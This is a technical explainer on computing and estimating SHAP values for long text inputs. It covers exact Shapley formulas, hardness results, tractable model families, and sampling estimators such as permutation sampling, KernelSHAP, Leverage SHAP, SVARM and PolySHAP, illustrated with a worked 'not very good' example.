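# Estimating SHAP Values for Long Inputs by Sampling: How Much Repeated Runs Stabilise the Attributions

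## Shapley values for a sequence and the cost of exact computation

A SHAP value is the share of a model's output attributed to one part of its input. For example, a sentiment classifier takes a restaurant review and returns a score, high for praise and low for complaint. SHAP values split that score among the words, showing which raised it and which lowered it. Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced SHAP, short for "SHapley Additive exPlanations", in 2017. It is based on a rule that the game theorist Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Many explanation methods now build on SHAP. *SHAP-Based Explanation Methods* (Mosca, Szigeti and colleagues, 2022) reviews 41 of them with language tasks in mind.

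The number of model runs needed to compute exact SHAP values doubles with every word added to the input, so beyond about twenty words people estimate the values from a random sample of those runs. Different samples can give different values for the same text. To judge how far off an estimate is, one first needs to know the quantity it approximates.

### Tokens, subsets and the value function

Language models process text as tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. One way to measure a token's contribution is to remove it and see how the output changes, but the change depends on which other tokens are present. Removing "not" from "not good" turns a complaint into praise, while removing it from a text that contains nothing else may barely change the score. A token's Shapley value is therefore a weighted average of its effect across every possible subset of the other tokens.

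A subset, in this setting, is the group of tokens left in the input while the others are masked (game theorists call it a coalition). Masking needs a concrete recipe, because a classifier cannot run on a hole. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*, put a padding token, the filler that brings texts to equal length, in place of each absent token. The value function $v(S)$ is the rule that gives the model's output for each subset $S$, and the masking recipe is part of it. Three kinds are common:

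- Baseline: absent tokens take fixed reference values, such as the padding token.
- Interventional: absent tokens take values drawn from example data, without regard to the tokens that remain, and $v(S)$ is the average output over those draws.
- Conditional: $v(S)$ is the average output over inputs that agree with the original on the tokens in $S$, so the replacements have to fit the remaining text.

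The three value functions can give different scores for the same model and text, and researchers disagree about which is right. The rule for turning a value function into scores is the same for all three.

### The formula and its axioms

For an input of $n$ tokens, with $N$ the full set, the Shapley value of token $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N,\; i \notin S} \frac{1}{n\binom{n-1}{|S|}}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

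The square bracket is the change in output when token $i$ joins the subset $S$, and the fraction in front is the weight given to that change. The binomial coefficient $\binom{n-1}{|S|}$ counts the subsets of the same size as $S$ that leave out token $i$. Each subset size from 0 to $n-1$ receives a total weight of $1/n$, split equally among the subsets of that size. Very small and very large subsets therefore each receive more weight than mid-sized ones, because there are fewer of them.

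The same number comes out of a second formula, which uses orderings. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty input one at a time, in some order $\pi$, and write $P_i^\pi$ for the tokens that arrive before $i$. Then

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\pi} \bigl[v(P_i^\pi \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^\pi)\bigr],$$

so a token's Shapley value is its average effect on arrival over all $n!$ orders. The formulas agree because a given subset $S$ comes immediately before token $i$ in exactly $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ of the $n!$ orders, and that share equals the fraction in the first formula.

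Shapley derived this average from four axioms, which Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) restate in *Shapley Values*. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the output for the full input minus the output for the empty one. Symmetry requires two tokens with the same effect on every subset to receive the same score. The dummy axiom gives zero to a token that never changes the output. Linearity requires that when one value function is the sum of two others, each token's score is the sum of its scores under those two. The formula above is the only way of assigning scores that satisfies all four axioms. When the players are the input features of a model's prediction, each score is a SHAP value, and the list of scores for all tokens of one input is its attribution map.

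### A worked example with three tokens

Take the text "not very good" and suppose that a classifier returns the following scores for its eight subsets: 0 for the empty input, −1 for "not", 0 for "very", 4 for "good", −1 for "not very", −3 for "not good", 5 for "very good" and −4 for all three. The subset formula gives sizes 0, 1 and 2 a weight of one third each, and the two subsets of size 1 split theirs. For "not", the four changes are −1 (joining nothing), −1 (joining "very"), −7 (joining "good") and −9 (joining "very good"), so

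$$\phi_{\text{not}} = \tfrac13(-1) + \tfrac16(-1) + \tfrac16(-7) + \tfrac13(-9) = -4.67.$$

The ordering formula gives the same figure. Each row below shows one order of adding the tokens and the change each token makes when added.

| Order of arrival | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| not, good, very | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| very, not, good | −1 | 0 | −3 |
| very, good, not | −9 | 0 | 5 |
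| good, not, very | −7 | −1 | 4 |
| good, very, not | −9 | 1 | 4 |
| Average (exact value) | −4.67 | −0.17 | 0.83 |

Every row sums to −4, the score of the full text, and so do the averages. "Good" scores 4 on its own but receives only 0.83, because in half of the orders it is added after "not" and lowers the score. "Very" strengthens whatever it joins, so it raises the score of "good" and lowers the score of "not good". The second case has twice the weight of the first, which makes the value for "very" slightly negative. The column for "not" runs from −1 to −9 around an average of −4.67, and this kind of spread causes all the sampling error discussed later.

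### Counting the evaluations

Three tokens took eight model evaluations, where an evaluation is one pass of the model on one masked version of the input. An input of $n$ tokens has $2^n$ subsets and needs one evaluation for each. The table uses a speed of about 60 evaluations a second, based on Yang and colleagues' timings of a BERT classifier, a modest-sized language model, on a single A100 graphics processor.

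| Tokens | Subsets | Time at 60 evaluations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 17 seconds |
| 15 | 32,768 | 9 minutes |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 4.9 hours |
| 25 | 33,554,432 | 6.5 days |
| 30 | 1,073,741,824 | 207 days |

A machine a thousand times as fast can handle only ten more tokens in the same time. The table assumes a baseline value function, which needs one pass per subset. An interventional value function that averages over 100 replacement examples needs 100 passes per subset, which increases the time for 20 tokens from 4.9 hours to 20 days.

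Exact computation also takes longer than necessary if a program goes through the orderings one by one without storing outputs, because it evaluates the same subsets repeatedly. The *Algorithms Comparison Matrix* in the documentation of Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch, lists the number of passes Captum's exact routine needs as the number of features times the factorial of that number. For ten tokens, that is about 36 million passes instead of 1,024, or a week instead of 17 seconds.

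SHAP's developers recommend the library's exact routine for fewer than about 15 features that differ from the background. They extend this to about 100 when the features form a fixed hierarchy of groups, but the routine then computes Owen values, a related quantity that uses only some combinations of tokens. Computing ordinary Shapley values for a text classifier takes minutes for 15 tokens and several hours for 20. Exact computation is practical for one sentence of that length, but not for a dataset of them or for a paragraph.

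### Why no general shortcut exists

If one can only feed inputs to a model and read its outputs, computing exact Shapley values requires evaluating all $2^n$ subsets. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues point out in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* that changing the value of any single subset changes the Shapley value of every player. In the example, if "very good" had scored 6 instead of 5, the Shapley value of "not" would fall by 1/3, and those of "very" and "good" would each rise by 1/6. The other seven subsets would have the same scores in both cases, so evaluating only those seven could not distinguish the two. This argument does not rely on any unproved assumption about computation.

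An algorithm with access to the model's internals could exploit the way the model computes, but exact Shapley values can still be hard to compute. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) proved this for weighted majority games, in which each player holds a number of votes and a subset is worth 1 if it has more than half of all the votes and 0 otherwise. Such a game can be described by a short list of numbers, yet computing its Shapley values is #P-complete, meaning as hard as any problem of counting the solutions to an efficiently checkable puzzle.

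Their proof reduces a counting problem to computing a Shapley value. The problem is to count the selections from a list of whole numbers that add up to exactly half the list's total. Each number becomes the votes of one player in a majority-vote game, and one more player gets a single vote. This last player changes the outcome only when the others in the subset hold exactly half of the original total, so each subset whose outcome it changes corresponds to one solution. They use lists whose solutions all have the same size, so the player's Shapley value is the number of solutions times a known constant. A fast method for computing Shapley values would therefore also count the solutions quickly, and computer scientists do not expect such a method to exist.

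A weighted majority game computes a weighted sum and applies a threshold, as the simplest kind of artificial neuron does. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) extends the hardness result to neural networks by building networks that imitate such games. Its results cover networks with sigmoid units and recurrent networks with ReLU units. A recurrent network reads a sequence token by token, updating an internal list of numbers, and a ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. For the recurrent networks, even deciding whether one token's baseline SHAP value is positive is hard.

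Their second argument for recurrent networks uses the efficiency axiom. Suppose the network outputs yes (1) or no (0), and the value function replaces absent tokens with uniformly random ones. The SHAP values of an input then sum to the network's output on that input minus the share of all sequences of that length for which the output is yes. A fast SHAP routine would therefore make it easy to recover that share and determine whether the network outputs yes for any sequence of that length. That problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no fast general method is known.

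These worst-case theorems prove that exact Shapley values are hard to compute for some networks in each family. A particular fine-tuned classifier could be easier, but we could only take advantage of that if we knew what made it easier. Otherwise, the argument about the eight subsets applies in full.

### Models that allow exact answers

The exceptions all depend on structure known in advance. The simplest is a limit on how many tokens interact at once. Any value function is a sum of contributions from single tokens, pairs, triples and so on, and the Shapley value splits each contribution equally among its tokens. In the example, "not" contributes −1 alone, "good" 4 alone, the pair "not" and "good" −6, the pair "very" and "good" 1, and the triple −2. The other contributions are zero. The Shapley value of "not" is therefore −1 plus half of −6 plus a third of −2, or −4.67 as before. Deng and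 Papadimitriou proved that when the value is a sum over pairs only, a player's Shapley value is half the total weight of its pairs. Computing the values this way takes about $n^2$ steps. A similar rule holds for groups of any fixed size.

Exact computation takes far fewer evaluations when the largest number of tokens that interact is known, even if their individual contributions are not. If no more than two tokens ever interact, a token's exact value is the average of its effect when added first and its effect when added last, which takes four evaluations. *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information* (2023) extends this to larger groups. For an input of $p$ features, it gives $2p$ evaluations per feature when at most three or four features interact, and on the order of $p^2$ when at most five or six do. With 30 tokens, the count for groups of five or six is 872 per token,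 so the whole input needs tens of thousands of evaluations instead of about a billion.

The result is exact only if the assumed limit on interaction size holds. Applied to "not very good", the first-and-last shortcut gives −5, −0.5 and 0.5. Each score is too low by 1/3, because the triple contributes −2 and the shortcut assigns half of that to each token instead of a third. A low limit is hard to justify for text. As Mosca and colleagues note, words interact strongly and take much of their meaning from context, and nothing guarantees that the interactions in a neural text classifier stop at any particular size.

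Decision trees have a different kind of usable structure, because each path through a tree tests only a few features. *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) presents TreeSHAP, an algorithm whose running time grows with $TLD^2$ for $T$ trees with at most $L$ leaves and depth $D$, where enumeration needs $TLM2^M$ for $M$ features. For 100 trees of depth 5 with 32 leaves each, and 30 features, the formulas give 80,000 steps for TreeSHAP and about $10^{14}$ for enumeration.

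Even exact SHAP values are exact only for a particular value function. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that the conditional version is #P-hard when the probabilities come from a finite dataset, and that TreeSHAP cannot be modified to compute it for decision trees in polynomial time. Marzouk and de la Higuera (2024), in *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations under Markovian Distributions*, describe TreeSHAP as an implementation of interventional SHAP, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that it supports two value functions. One weights each branch by the share of training data that reaches it, and the other averages over a reference dataset. Their results differ whenever features are correlated.

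For sequences, the best-understood tractable model is the weighted automaton. It starts from a list of numbers, multiplies the list by a fixed matrix for each token it reads, and combines the final list into one output, $f(w) = \alpha^T A_{w_1} A_{w_2} \cdots A_{w_n}\beta$. Because every step is a multiplication, one can sum over subsets position by position. Let $x_j$ be the actual token at position $j$ and $z_j$ its baseline replacement. In the product

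$$\alpha^T \prod_{j=1}^{n} \bigl(A_{z_j} + t\,A_{x_j}\bigr)\,\beta,$$

the coefficient of $t^k$ is the sum of the outputs over all subsets of size $k$. Putting $A_{x_i} - A_{z_i}$ at position $i$ gives the summed effects of token $i$, sorted by subset size, and the Shapley weights depend on nothing else. The $2^n$ subsets have collapsed into one product of $n$ matrices with a bookkeeping variable. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that the harder conditional version is also computable in polynomial time for these automata, if each token in the background data depends only on the one before it.

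Weighted automata are equivalent to a type of recurrent network without ReLU units, so a small change in architecture can make exact SHAP hard to compute. Marzouk, Bassan and Katz (2025), in *SHAP Meets Tensor Networks*, found a similar divide among binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. Exact SHAP takes polynomial time when the layers have bounded width, but it stays hard for wide layers even when the number of layers is fixed. None of these tractable families includes the transformers behind current language models.

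One can still replace a difficult model with a tractable one. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) fits a tensor network, a chain or web of small arrays multiplied together, to the original model and computes the network's Shapley values exactly. On small tabular regression problems, this ran 25 to 1,000 times faster than sampling at similar accuracy. The values are exact only for the network, so their accuracy for the original model depends on how closely the network approximates it.

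### The exact value, an estimate, and a run

For a long text and an ordinary neural classifier, Shapley values have to be estimated because exact computation is impractical. The exact attribution map is still a fixed list of numbers once the model, the text and the value function are fixed. Sampling methods estimate it by evaluating only a random selection of the subsets and calculating scores from those. A run is one complete estimate made with its own random seed, and its budget is the number of model evaluations it uses.

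Suppose that a run on "not very good" may use only two of the six orderings. One run draws the first two rows of the table and reports −1, −0.5 and −2.5 for "not", "very" and "good". Another draws "very, good, not" and "good, very, not" and reports −9, 0.5 and 4.5. "Good" is the most damaging word in the first run and the most favourable in the second. Both sets of scores add up to −4, so checking the efficiency axiom would not reveal that either is wrong. The average of the two runs is −5, 0 and 1, which is closer to the exact value for every token than either run alone. These draws are deliberately lopsided, and a typical pair of runs would disagree less.

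These errors are visible because the table's last row gives the exact values. With a hundred tokens, exact values are unavailable, so researchers need a substitute. Covert and Lee (2021), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, measured the error of their estimators on census data against "true" values that were themselves estimates, from samples large enough for the values to stabilise.

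## How subsets of tokens are sampled

Every sampling method needs a rule for choosing which subsets to run through the model and a rule for turning the outputs into scores. With a neural network, the model evaluations take most of the time, so methods differ mainly in how much information they get from each one.

### Permutation sampling

The simplest method follows from the ordering formula: draw some orderings at random and average each token's effect on arrival over those. Mayer and Wüthrich credit this approach to Castro and colleagues, who published it in 2009, and to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who used it to explain the predictions of classifiers. The procedure is:

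1. Evaluate the empty input and the full input, and store both outputs.
2. Draw a random ordering of the $n$ tokens.
3. Add the tokens to the empty input one at a time in that ordering. Evaluate the model after each addition and credit the change in output to the token just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new orderings until the budget runs out, then report each token's average change.

An ordering passes through $n+1$ subsets, but the empty and full inputs are the same every time, so each ordering needs $n-1$ new evaluations and gives one measured change for every token. For a text of 100 tokens, 2,000 evaluations are enough for 20 orderings, so each score is an average of 20 changes. Drawing separate subsets for each token would take two evaluations per change, so 2,000 evaluations would give only 10 changes per token.

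Because each score is an average of observed changes in the model's output, it cannot fall outside the range of those changes. A token that never interacts with another receives its exact score from a single ordering. The disadvantage is that each output affects the scores of at most two tokens, the one just added and the one added next.

The effect of adding a token, such as "not" in "not very good", often depends on how many tokens are already in the subset. *Approximating the Shapley Value without Marginal Contributions* (Kolpaczki, Bengs and colleagues, 2023) describes variants that group the changes in output from adding a token by the size of the subset it joins. Some sample every size equally often, while others calculate how many samples each size should get. This prevents a run from measuring "not" mostly in small subsets by chance.

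### Adding the reversed ordering

A cheaper way to balance the positions is to follow each ordering with its reverse. A token that arrives early in one then arrives late in the other. The reversed ordering costs another $n-1$ evaluations, and the subsets it passes through are the complements of those in the original ordering. The complement of a subset contains exactly the tokens that the subset leaves out. For "not very good" there are three such pairs of orderings:

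| Ordering and its reverse | not | very | good |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good + good, very, not | −5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| not, good, very + very, good, not | −5 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| very, not, good + good, not, very | −4 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact value | −4.67 | −0.17 | 0.83 |

A single ordering gives "not" a value anywhere from −1 to −9, while averaging an ordering with its reverse gives a value between −4 and −5. Single orderings vary this much because each one assigns the whole contribution of an interacting group to whichever of its tokens comes last. If the group has two tokens, the reversed ordering assigns the contribution to the other token, so the average splits it equally, as the Shapley value does. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that an ordering and its reverse give exact Shapley values when no more than two tokens ever interact.

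Larger groups cause the remaining error. In the first row of the table, "not" and "good" each get half of the triple's contribution of −2 and "very" gets none, instead of each token getting a third. This makes the value for "very" too high by 2/3 and the other two values too low by 1/3. In general, a pair of orderings splits a group's contribution equally between its first and last members and gives nothing to those in between.

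### KernelSHAP

Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP in the 2017 paper that introduced SHAP. It treats the Shapley values as the coefficients of a linear regression. The regression predicts the output for a subset by adding up the scores of the tokens in it, and it chooses the scores that make these predictions as close as possible to the model's real outputs. The result depends on how much weight each subset gets. With the right weights, a regression on all the subsets returns the Shapley values exactly. The weight of a subset of size $k$ is

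$$w(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)},$$

and the scores are the solution of

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(\emptyset)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i - v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i}\phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset).$$

The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full inputs, which is why they appear as a constraint that the scores must satisfy exactly. KernelSHAP solves the same problem on a sample:

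1. Evaluate the empty and full inputs.
2. Draw a size $k$ between 1 and $n-1$ with probability proportional to $1/(k(n-k))$, then draw $k$ tokens at random and evaluate that subset.
3. Repeat step 2 until the budget runs out.
4. Solve the constrained regression on the sampled subsets, counting every draw equally.

The draws count equally in step 4 because step 2 already selects subsets in proportion to their weights. The solution has a closed form, which Covert and Lee derive. Write each sampled subset as a list $z$ of zeros and ones marking which tokens are present. Let $\hat A$ be the average of $zz^T$ over the sample and $\hat b$ the average of $z\,(v(z)-v(\emptyset))$. Then

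$$\hat\phi = \hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b - \mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^T\hat A^{-1}\hat b - v(N) + v(\emptyset)}{\mathbf 1^T\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right).$$

Here $\hat A^{-1}\hat b$ is the ordinary least-squares solution, and the rest of the formula adjusts it so that the scores have the right sum. Every output affects every token's score. For 100 tokens and 2,000 subsets, the calculation takes tens of millions of arithmetic steps, very little compared with running a language model 2,000 times.

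With three tokens, $w(1)$ and $w(2)$ are both 1/3, so the six subsets between empty and full count equally. The constraint requires the three scores to sum to −4, so the scores of "very" and "good" must sum to −4 minus the score of "not". The model's output of 5 for "very good" therefore suggests −9 for "not", while its output of −1 for "not" alone suggests −1. The best compromise is the midpoint, −5. Similarly, "very" gets −0.5, the midpoint of 0 and −1, and "good" gets 0.5, the midpoint of 4 and −3. The midpoints sum to −5 instead of −4, so least squares adds 1/3 to each, which gives the exact values of −4.67, −0.17 and 0.83.

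With a small sample, the regression can give a token a score far outside the range of its actual effects. If a run evaluates only "not" and "good" besides the empty and full inputs, the regression fits both outputs exactly with scores of −1 and 4. "Very" must then get −7 for the scores to sum to −4. The effect of "very" is between −1 and 1 in every ordering, so permutation sampling could not produce that score.

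*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) shows that when the value function averages over several replacement examples, running the regression on the averaged outputs gives the same scores as running it separately for each example and averaging the results.

### Sampling subsets in complementary pairs

Covert and Lee recommend also evaluating the complement of every subset drawn. This paired sampling halves the number of independent draws a budget allows, but usually makes the estimates more accurate. In the example, each complementary pair gives the midpoint for one token.

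Suppose a run evaluates "good" with its complement "not very", and "not" with its complement "very good". The outputs are 4, −1, −1 and 5, in that order. The first pair gives "good" a score of 0.5, and the second gives "not" a score of −5. The scores must sum to −4, which leaves 0.5 for "very". The exact value for "very" is −0.17, so this run gets its sign wrong. The run never evaluated "very" alone or its complement "not good", which would have measured "very" directly.

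These scores match the first row of the table of paired orderings, because the ordering "not, very, good" and its reverse pass through exactly these four subsets. With three tokens, any two complementary pairs correspond to one ordering and its reverse, so the two methods give the same scores, but with more tokens they differ. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that paired KernelSHAP is also exact when at most two tokens interact, once the sample contains enough different subsets to determine the scores. They still prefer paired permutation sampling, because the regression in KernelSHAP can let interactions among some tokens affect the scores of others.

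For example, suppose the text is "not very good today" and "today" never changes the output, so its Shapley value is 0. A run draws "not", "very" and "good", each with its complement. The midpoints are again −5, −0.5 and 0.5, and this time the regression can match all three. They sum to −5, but all four scores must sum to −4, so "today" receives a score of 1, the most favourable in the text. Any ordering of the four tokens would have given it 0. Sampling more subsets would move its score back towards 0.

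### The unbiased version of KernelSHAP

An estimator is unbiased if its average over infinitely many runs equals the exact value. Covert and Lee could not establish this for KernelSHAP, because both $\hat A$ and $\hat b$ change from run to run and the formula divides one by the other. They noticed that only $\hat b$ depends on the model. The matrix that $\hat A$ estimates, $A$, contains the probability that each token, or each pair of tokens, is in a random subset, and can be calculated in advance. With three tokens, the probability is 1/2 for each token and 1/6 for each pair. Their unbiased version uses the exact $A$ and estimates only $b$.

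On the four subsets above, however, the unbiased version gives −5.58, −1.08 and 2.67, which are all further from the exact values than the original's −5, 0.5 and 0.5. "Not" and "good" never appear together in that sample. The regression compensates for this when it uses the sampled matrix $\hat A$, but not when it uses the exact $A$, which is based on the expected mix of subsets. Covert and Lee found that the original has almost no bias in practice and varies less between runs, and they recommend it.

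Mayer and Wüthrich later answered no to the theoretical question. A run can, by chance, draw too few different subsets to determine the scores. For example, drawing "not" and "very good" twice each determines the score of "not" but leaves many ways to divide the rest between "very" and "good". KernelSHAP then has no unique answer, so its average over all possible runs is undefined unless the software adds a rule for such cases. Drawing too few different subsets is very unlikely when the sample is much larger than the number of tokens.

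### Drawing more or fewer subsets of each size

KernelSHAP draws mostly very small and very large subsets. The alternative of drawing every size equally often is the basis of a method called Leverage SHAP. For a text of 100 tokens, the two choices lead to very different samples:

| Tokens left in the input | Share of draws, KernelSHAP | Share of draws, all sizes equally likely |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or 99 | 19.5% | 2.0% |
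| 2 to 10, or 90 to 98 | 39.1% | 18.2% |
| 11 to 89 | 41.4% | 79.8% |

The SHAP library favours very small and very large subsets even more strongly. Its KernelSHAP routine, described in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2024), starts with single tokens and their complements and then moves to the next size. It includes all subsets of a size if the budget is large enough that random sampling would be expected to draw each of them at least once. Once the budget is too small for that, it draws the rest at random from the remaining sizes. With 10 features and a budget of 100 subsets, it takes all 20 subsets of sizes 1 and 9 and samples the other 80. Including all subsets of sizes 2 and 8 as well would require a budget of 268.

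For 100 tokens, the same rule makes the routine include all 200 subsets of sizes 1 and 99 once the budget reaches about 1,000, but it needs about 81,000 to include sizes 2 and 98. At most realistic budgets, then, 200 evaluations are the same in every run, and runs differ only in the rest. The library also samples each subset together with its complement, except for subsets containing exactly half of the features. Olsen and Jullum could not tell whether that exception was deliberate.

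Their own improvement concerns the weights. KernelSHAP may draw the same subset several times, and it then counts that subset several times in the regression. Whether a subset counts once or three times is a matter of luck and has nothing to do with the model. Olsen and Jullum replace the count by its expected value, given that the subset appears at all. If one draw selects subset $S$ with probability $p_S$ and there are $L$ draws, the new weight is proportional to

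$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L}.$$

For 100 tokens and 1,000 draws, every sampled subset of one token gets 1.57 times the weight of a mid-sized subset, instead of 1, 2 or 3 times depending on how often it is drawn. A subset of two tokens gets 1.005 times that weight, because it is almost never drawn twice. In a text this long, the correction therefore matters mainly for subsets of sizes 1 and 99. If there are enough samples for the SHAP library to include all subsets of those sizes, the correction changes little. In shorter inputs, repeated draws are common and the correction affects many more subsets.

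Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, question the choice of sizes itself. In a regression, the leverage score of a data point measures how unusual it is compared with the others, and hence how much the fit may depend on it. Statisticians often sample in proportion to these scores when measurements are expensive. Musco and Witter prove that the leverage score of a subset of size $k$ is $1/\binom{n}{k}$, so the scores of all subsets of any one size sum to 1. Sampling by leverage therefore means drawing every size equally often. Leverage SHAP works as follows:

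1. Draw a size between 1 and $n-1$, all equally likely, and then draw that many tokens at random.
2. Evaluate the subset and its complement, and never use the same pair twice.
3. Solve the KernelSHAP regression, giving each subset its weight $w(k)$ divided by its probability of being in the sample.

Step 3 compensates for the different sampling. In a 100-token text, Leverage SHAP draws subsets of 50 tokens more often than KernelSHAP does, but gives each one about 1/25 of the weight of a single-token subset in the regression. Both methods therefore approximate the same regression. For three tokens they are identical, because KernelSHAP already draws sizes 1 and 2 equally often. The released code also fixes the number of subsets of each size in advance, which removes another source of variation between runs. Leverage SHAP needs no more model evaluations than KernelSHAP and has a mathematical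 guarantee on its accuracy.

### Reusing outputs without a regression

One can also reuse outputs by averaging them directly. A token's Shapley value is a weighted average of the outputs for subsets that contain it, minus a weighted average for subsets that do not. For "not", these averages are −2.33 and 2.33, and their difference is −4.67. Kolpaczki and colleagues base a method called SVARM on this:

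1. Keep two running averages for every token, one for subsets with the token and one for subsets without it. Spend about $2n$ evaluations to give each average a first value.
2. Draw a subset whose size $k$ has probability proportional to $1/k$, evaluate it, and add the output to the "with" average of every token in it.
3. Draw a subset whose size $k$ has probability proportional to $1/(n-k)$, evaluate it, and add the output to the "without" average of every token missing from it.
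4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the budget runs out, then subtract each token's "without" average from its "with" average.

The probabilities correct for large subsets updating many "with" averages at once, and no other probabilities give each average the right mix of subset sizes. For 100 tokens, one evaluation updates about 19 averages. A budget of 2,000 evaluations leaves 1,800 after the first step, which is enough for about 170 outputs in every average. Permutation sampling gives 20 changes per token with the same budget.

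More data does not always give a better estimate. Permutation sampling measures the change caused by one token, which is often small in a long text. SVARM takes the difference between two averages of whole outputs, each over different subsets, and those outputs vary with all the other tokens too. For example, a review might score 0.9 or 0.1 depending on which half of it is masked, while masking any one word changes the score by 0.01. The 170 outputs are then much noisier than the 20 changes.

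Stratified SVARM, from the same paper, reduces this noise by keeping separate averages for each subset size, since outputs for subsets of similar size tend to be more alike. This also lets each evaluation update one average for every token, whether the token is present or not. However, the method must keep far more averages, about 20,000 for a text of 100 tokens.

### Sampling through an integral

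Another approach gives every token the same chance of being kept. To measure token $i$, choose a probability $q$ and include each of the other tokens with that probability, independently. Let $e_i(q)$ be the average change in output when token $i$ joins such a random subset. The game theorist Guillermo Owen showed in 1972 that

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 e_i(q)\,dq.$$

The method is called Owen sampling, or sampling from the multilinear extension, the function from which Owen derived the formula. *A Multilinear Sampling Algorithm to Estimate Shapley Values* (2020) applies it to machine learning models. *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, describes taking evenly spaced values of $q$ between 0 and 1, or drawing the samples in opposing pairs to reduce their variance.

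Evenly spaced values of $q$ introduce a systematic error. For "not" in "not very good", $e(q) = -1 - 6q - 2q^2$, and its integral is −4.67. The trapezoid rule with only $q = 0$, 0.5 and 1, where the average effects are −1, −4.5 and −9, gives −4.75. Drawing more subsets at these three values makes the estimate converge to −4.75 rather than −4.67. Using five values reduces the error to 0.02, and drawing $q$ at random removes the systematic error. Pollmann and Staudacher (2026), in *On Importance Sampling and Multilinear Extensions for Approximating Shapley Values*, discuss the bias of Owen sampling and propose several unbiased versions.

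An estimator can also be unbiased for a quantity other than the Shapley value. In *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Liu, Parilina and Zhao (2026) combine Owen's formula with leverage scores and prove that their estimator is unbiased for a semivalue, a weighted average of a token's effects that may weight subset sizes differently from the Shapley value. Their semivalue gives more weight to the smallest and largest subsets. Averaging many runs would bring the result closer to that semivalue, which can differ from the Shapley value when a token's effect depends on how many other tokens are present.

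### Fitting decision trees and correcting the result

KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP approximate the model with a linear function, which describes text poorly when words interact. Several newer methods use a more flexible approximation whose Shapley values are still easy to compute. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) introduces one of them, Regression MSR. It can use gradient-boosted decision trees, which are many small trees, each trained to correct the errors of those before it.

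The method relies on the linearity axiom. If $f$ is the approximation, then $\phi_i(v) = \phi_i(f) + \phi_i(v-f)$, so the Shapley value of the model is that of the approximation plus that of its errors. The procedure is:

1. Evaluate a random sample of subsets.
2. Train the trees to predict the model's output from the list of tokens present.
3. Compute the trees' Shapley values exactly.
4. Estimate the Shapley values of the errors from the sample, by adding and subtracting whole outputs much as SVARM does, and add them to the result.

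Suppose the trees for "not very good" learn the effects of "not" and "good" but ignore "very". Their predictions are 0 for the empty input, −1 for "not", 4 for "good" and −3 for "not good", with or without "very". The trees' own Shapley values are −4 for "not", 0 for "very" and 1 for "good". Their only errors are 1 for "very good" and −1 for the full text, and the Shapley values of those errors are −0.67, −0.17 and −0.17, in the same order. Adding the two sets of values gives the exact Shapley values. The sampling in step 4 then averages errors between −1 and 1 instead of outputs between −4 and 5.

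Witter and colleagues found that using the same subsets to train the trees and to measure their errors makes the correction too weak, because trees fit their training examples especially well and the measured errors are too small. They use cross-fitting, which splits the sample into parts. For each part, it trains trees on the other parts and uses that part to correct them, then averages the results. This makes the estimator unbiased. If the approximation is a linear function fitted with the Leverage SHAP weights on all the samples at once, the correction is zero and the method reduces to Leverage SHAP.

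Regression MSR works even if the model does not behave like a set of trees, because the correction in step 4 eventually removes any error. The trees only need to be accurate enough to keep the correction small. With only a few evaluations per token, there may be too little data to train them well, and a linear fit can be the better choice.

### Adding interactions to the regression

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, keep KernelSHAP's regression but add terms for groups of tokens. A term for "not" and "good" together, for example, counts only when both are present. After the fit, each token receives its own coefficient plus an equal share of the coefficient of every group it belongs to:

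$$\phi_i = \beta_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{\beta_T}{|T|}.$$

Fumagalli and colleagues prove that this gives the exact Shapley values when the regression uses all subsets, whichever groups one includes. A poor choice of groups therefore makes estimates from small samples less accurate, but they still approach the same values as the sample grows.

The amount of computation grows quickly with the length of the text. Including all pairs for 100 tokens requires 5,050 coefficients, and adding all triples raises this to 166,750. The method needs more evaluations than coefficients, and the time to solve the regression grows with the square of the number of coefficients. Adding every triple is therefore impractical for a paragraph. One would have to know in advance which groups matter, or include only a few.

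Fumagalli and colleagues prove that paired KernelSHAP gives exactly the same scores as PolySHAP with all pairs included, without fitting the extra coefficients for pairs. To see why, suppose that two tokens contribute 1 to the output whenever both are present. Their contribution to the difference between the output for a subset and the output for its complement is then 1 if the subset contains both tokens, 0 if it contains one, and −1 if it contains neither. This equals the number of the two tokens in the subset, minus 1, which is a linear function that the ordinary regression can fit exactly, whereas no linear function fits the corresponding difference for a triple.

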